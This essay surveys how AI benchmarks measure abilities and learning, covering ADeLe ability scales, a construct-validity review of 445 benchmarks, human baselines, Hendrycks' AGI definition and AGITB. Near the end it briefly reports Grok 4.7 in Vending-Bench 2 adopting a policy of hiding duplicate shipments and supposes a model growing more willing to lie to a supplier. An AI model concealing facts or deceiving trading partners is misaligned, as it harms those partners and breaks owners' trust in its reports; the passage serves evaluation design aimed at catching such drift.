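Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on scales for the abilities they require. Many of the benchmarks required abilities they weren't supposed to test, or covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that a model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two demand such different things. It also reports that the scales predict success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This accuracy is much better evidence that the scales measure something real than a high score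 on another benchmark would be.

The researchers still had to choose the abilities themselves. They could instead have looked for statistical patterns in many models' scores, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these patterns can change whenever new models are added. The *ADELE technical blog* therefore defends fixing a moderate number of abilities in advance.

The ratings apply to single questions, which is the more serious limitation for tests of learning. One scale covers learning and abstraction, but only the kind needed to answer one question. It can't show whether a system does better on the hundredth task because of what it learned from the first 99. A future scale could rate tasks by how much practice a competent person needs to learn them.

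### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Even a test that does not claim to cover everything can fail to measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem of construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 from six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 papers and answered 21 questions about each.

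| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were of concepts that researchers disagree about. More than a quarter of the benchmarks also relied at least partly on material that happened to be available, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the mathematics exam AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

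The paper's eight recommendations include defining the ability precisely, testing unrelated skills separately and analysing what kinds of mistakes models make. Bean and colleagues apply them to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination.

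The review has limits too. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also relies on what papers report, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never discusses validity. It does not cover benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most of the recent tests of learning came out after the period it covers.

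Some tests can compare an agent with a copy that has no memory. The comparison can show that experience helped, but not what the agent learned. In *EmbodiedCLBench*, for instance, part of the gain came from learning the simulator's conventions.

Psychologists also check whether scores are similar on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less closely related on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. For learning, researchers could check whether the agents that gain most from experience with databases also gain most from experience with unfamiliar games. If they don't, the two tests probably measure different things, even if both are described as tests of learning.

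### Which people, and how well they did

Comparisons with people often leave out the details needed to interpret them. *HumanVQA* (2026) looked at 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the test conditions and the statistic used.

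The number of people tested and the criterion for human success can each change a benchmark's result. *Vending-Bench* had a baseline of one person, while ARC-AGI-3 counted a game as solvable by humans if two out of about ten people finished it.

Payment affects what people try to do on a test. Bieger and colleagues note that a child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test might tick boxes to make a nice pattern. The adults who tried ARC-AGI-3 earned a bonus for each game they finished, but the benchmark scores an AI by how few actions it takes. The bonus gave people no reason to save actions, so they might have used fewer if the testers had paid them to do so.

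The choice of statistic can turn a win into a loss. Suppose ten people try a puzzle. Five give up, and the others solve it in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 moves. An AI solves it in 35:

- It loses to the best person, who needed 20 moves.
- It beats the median successful person, who needed 40.
- It does better than eight of the ten people who tried.

All three statements are true, and which one matters depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether AI could do a typical employee's job should compare it with the ordinary performance of people with similar training, while a researcher studying whether AI has reached the limits of human ability should compare it with the best people.

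Hernández-Orallo recommends percentiles over a comparison with the human average, which developers often treat as the threshold for "human-level" performance. But a small improvement can move a system past most people on a test where everyone scores about the same. The simplest remedy is to publish every person's result and how many gave up. Publishing complete recordings is riskier because a model could learn the solutions from them.

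### Training for the test

Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers start working towards it. According to Raji and colleagues, the focus on chess in the 1960s led AI researchers to concentrate more on searching through possible moves and less on other problems and methods. Keeping the questions secret doesn't fully prevent this. Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC material, even though the test puzzles were secret.

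Methods can gradually become suited to one particular benchmark without any dishonesty, because each year researchers keep the ones that did best on it. Bean and colleagues compare this to using the same practice exam over and over.

Defenders can reply that benchmarks are supposed to attract effort. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helped bring about modern deep learning, which has been useful far beyond ImageNet. If practising on millions of puzzles makes a model better at unfamiliar problems in general, its higher score reflects a real improvement.

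Testers therefore need to check whether the improvement carries over to something the developers didn't prepare for. Rewording the questions is a weak version of this check. A stronger check is what Hernández-Orallo calls sandbox evaluation, in which developers get the environment but not the test tasks, as in the Animal-AI Olympics. But repeated competitions would still reveal what kinds of task to expect, so designers have to keep inventing new kinds.

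### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to avoid an arbitrary collection of tasks by starting from research on human intelligence. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human abilities according to how people's scores on different tests vary together. They chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%:

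| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

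The tests of memory storage include recalling a shopping list or summarising the end of a story draft from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both models zero for memory storage, and consider this deficit perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are a choice. Their measure gives a good synthetic voice three points, the same as remembering the gist of stories, films and past events. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half the total score to sensing and moving. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body could therefore get 100% on the first measure and 50% on the second. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities that the theory includes.

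Adding the parts also lets a strength hide a fatal weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory storage and still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem with the generalised mean:

Mₚ = [(x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

where each x is the fraction of the available points for one ability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 57%. Smaller values of p penalise weaknesses more. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 gets 49%. As p approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is zero if any ability is zero.

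However, the geometric mean is too harsh. If GPT-5 had earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its geometric mean would have risen from zero to 49%, while its ordinary total would have risen from 57% to 58%. The paper instead combines the results for a range of values of p, which avoids relying on one extreme formula, though no formula can determine how much memory a particular job needs.

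The simplest answer to these objections is to report all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Google DeepMind has taken a similar approach with a framework that produces a profile of abilities. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) introduced the framework, along with a public competition to design the tests.

Even a profile depends on what testers count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues see long contexts and search tools as workarounds that hide the lack of real memory, partly because they don't scale to weeks of experience. But an agent that saves a shopping list in a file can read it back the next day. The assessor decides whether the agent gets credit for this, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory among the choices the theory leaves open.

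Even a perfect memory score wouldn't show that a system learns, because storing an experience is different from using it to improve at later tasks, as the essay *Continual Learning* points out. The essay also says that AI had made no measurable progress in continual learning, which would make it impossible to forecast when AGI will arrive. The claim about progress is now out of date for agents that learn through notes and records, because several 2026 benchmarks measure how much their experience helps them.

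### Predicting meaningless signals

Šprogar deals with contamination by removing everything a system could already know about. Šprogar (2025), in *AGITB*, proposes 12 tests in which a system receives a row of zeros and ones at each step and has to predict the next row. In one example, these three rows repeat:

1. 000001
2. 000010
3. 000100

A person would soon notice that the 1 moves left twice and then returns to the start. The tests mostly use random patterns, so knowing chemistry or English doesn't help. Memorising every pattern is impractical because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with their length and width.

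Practice at finding patterns could still help, but Šprogar rules that out as well. The first test requires a system to start without any knowledge and predict only zeros until it receives some input. A trained language model fails this test by definition. Šprogar informally tried ChatGPT-4o on one of the later tests anyway. The model could follow patterns of two alternating rows, but not the three-row pattern above, so Šprogar stopped testing.

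AGITB excludes prior knowledge more strictly than ARC, which lets solvers use core knowledge of objects and space. This makes it a very clean test of learning from nothing, but not of how people learn, since they start with some knowledge. Šprogar assumes that humans pass all 12 tests, although several would require comparing the internal states of two brains. He acknowledges that an adult might appear to fail the first test, and that only a fetal brain receiving its first input would clearly meet its condition.

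Some of the other requirements describe how brains supposedly work rather than how well something learns. A system must eventually lose the ability to adapt to new patterns, so one that could keep learning forever would fail. Two systems that start out different must also stay different, no matter how long they receive the same input.

Šprogar considers the tests necessary for general intelligence, but not sufficient. It seems doubtful that a system needs to pass them to behave usefully. GPT-6 Astra would fail the first test because it is trained on vast amounts of data, yet it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Failing AGITB is therefore almost no evidence that a system isn't useful. Passing would show that a new kind of system can find simple patterns without training, but not that it could learn to make coffee in a reasonable time. The result would still interest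 researchers who want to build such systems.

### Testing a system while it changes

Most of the measures above describe a system at one moment. Bieger and colleagues argued in 2016 that measuring a system this way misses the main distinguishing feature of an adaptive system, which is that it changes. They thought it futile to look for a single test, or even one standard set of tests, because systems and their purposes vary so much. They called instead for a theory of tasks that would let evaluators design a suitable test for each question.

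Such a test might check whether practice on one task is worth the time it takes away from another. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten hours to learn to make coffee. One copy spends all ten hours on coffee, while another spends four on tea and six on coffee. If the second makes better coffee, the tea practice was worthwhile. Adding four hours of tea practice to ten hours of coffee practice couldn't show this, because the second copy would have had more practice overall.

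Bieger and colleagues also wanted evaluators to make conditions gradually worse, for example by adding noise to a robot's camera, and measure how quickly performance falls. If it suddenly drops to zero, the evaluator should find out why, because the robot would score zero whether it had broken down or had sensibly stopped and asked for help.

One proposed test of whether a system understands something requires the system to predict it, use it to achieve goals, explain it and recreate it. An agent that has learned how a coffee machine works should be able to say what a button will do, make coffee, explain why the machine stopped and describe how to build a simple version. This test is harder to score than a count of finished cups, but it is also harder to pass by copying a sequence of button presses.

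An adaptive system can also change in ways its owner doesn't want. Bieger and colleagues say a general AI should adapt its behaviour to new situations but keep its core values. For example, a test of Grok 4.7's honesty on its first day in *Vending-Bench 2* could have missed its later policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

Testing a changing system has practical drawbacks. Results go out of date as the system learns, and the system may learn from the test itself. A fixed benchmark keeps the system the same, so the results stay current and other researchers can repeat the test more easily.

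Evaluators can get most of both benefits by saving copies of the system on, say, days 1, 30 and 90, giving every copy the same secret tasks, and deleting the copies afterwards. The working system then learns nothing from the test. If the day 90 copy is better at coffee but worse at tea, or more willing to lie to a supplier, the owner will know roughly when the change happened and can search the system's notes from that period for the cause.
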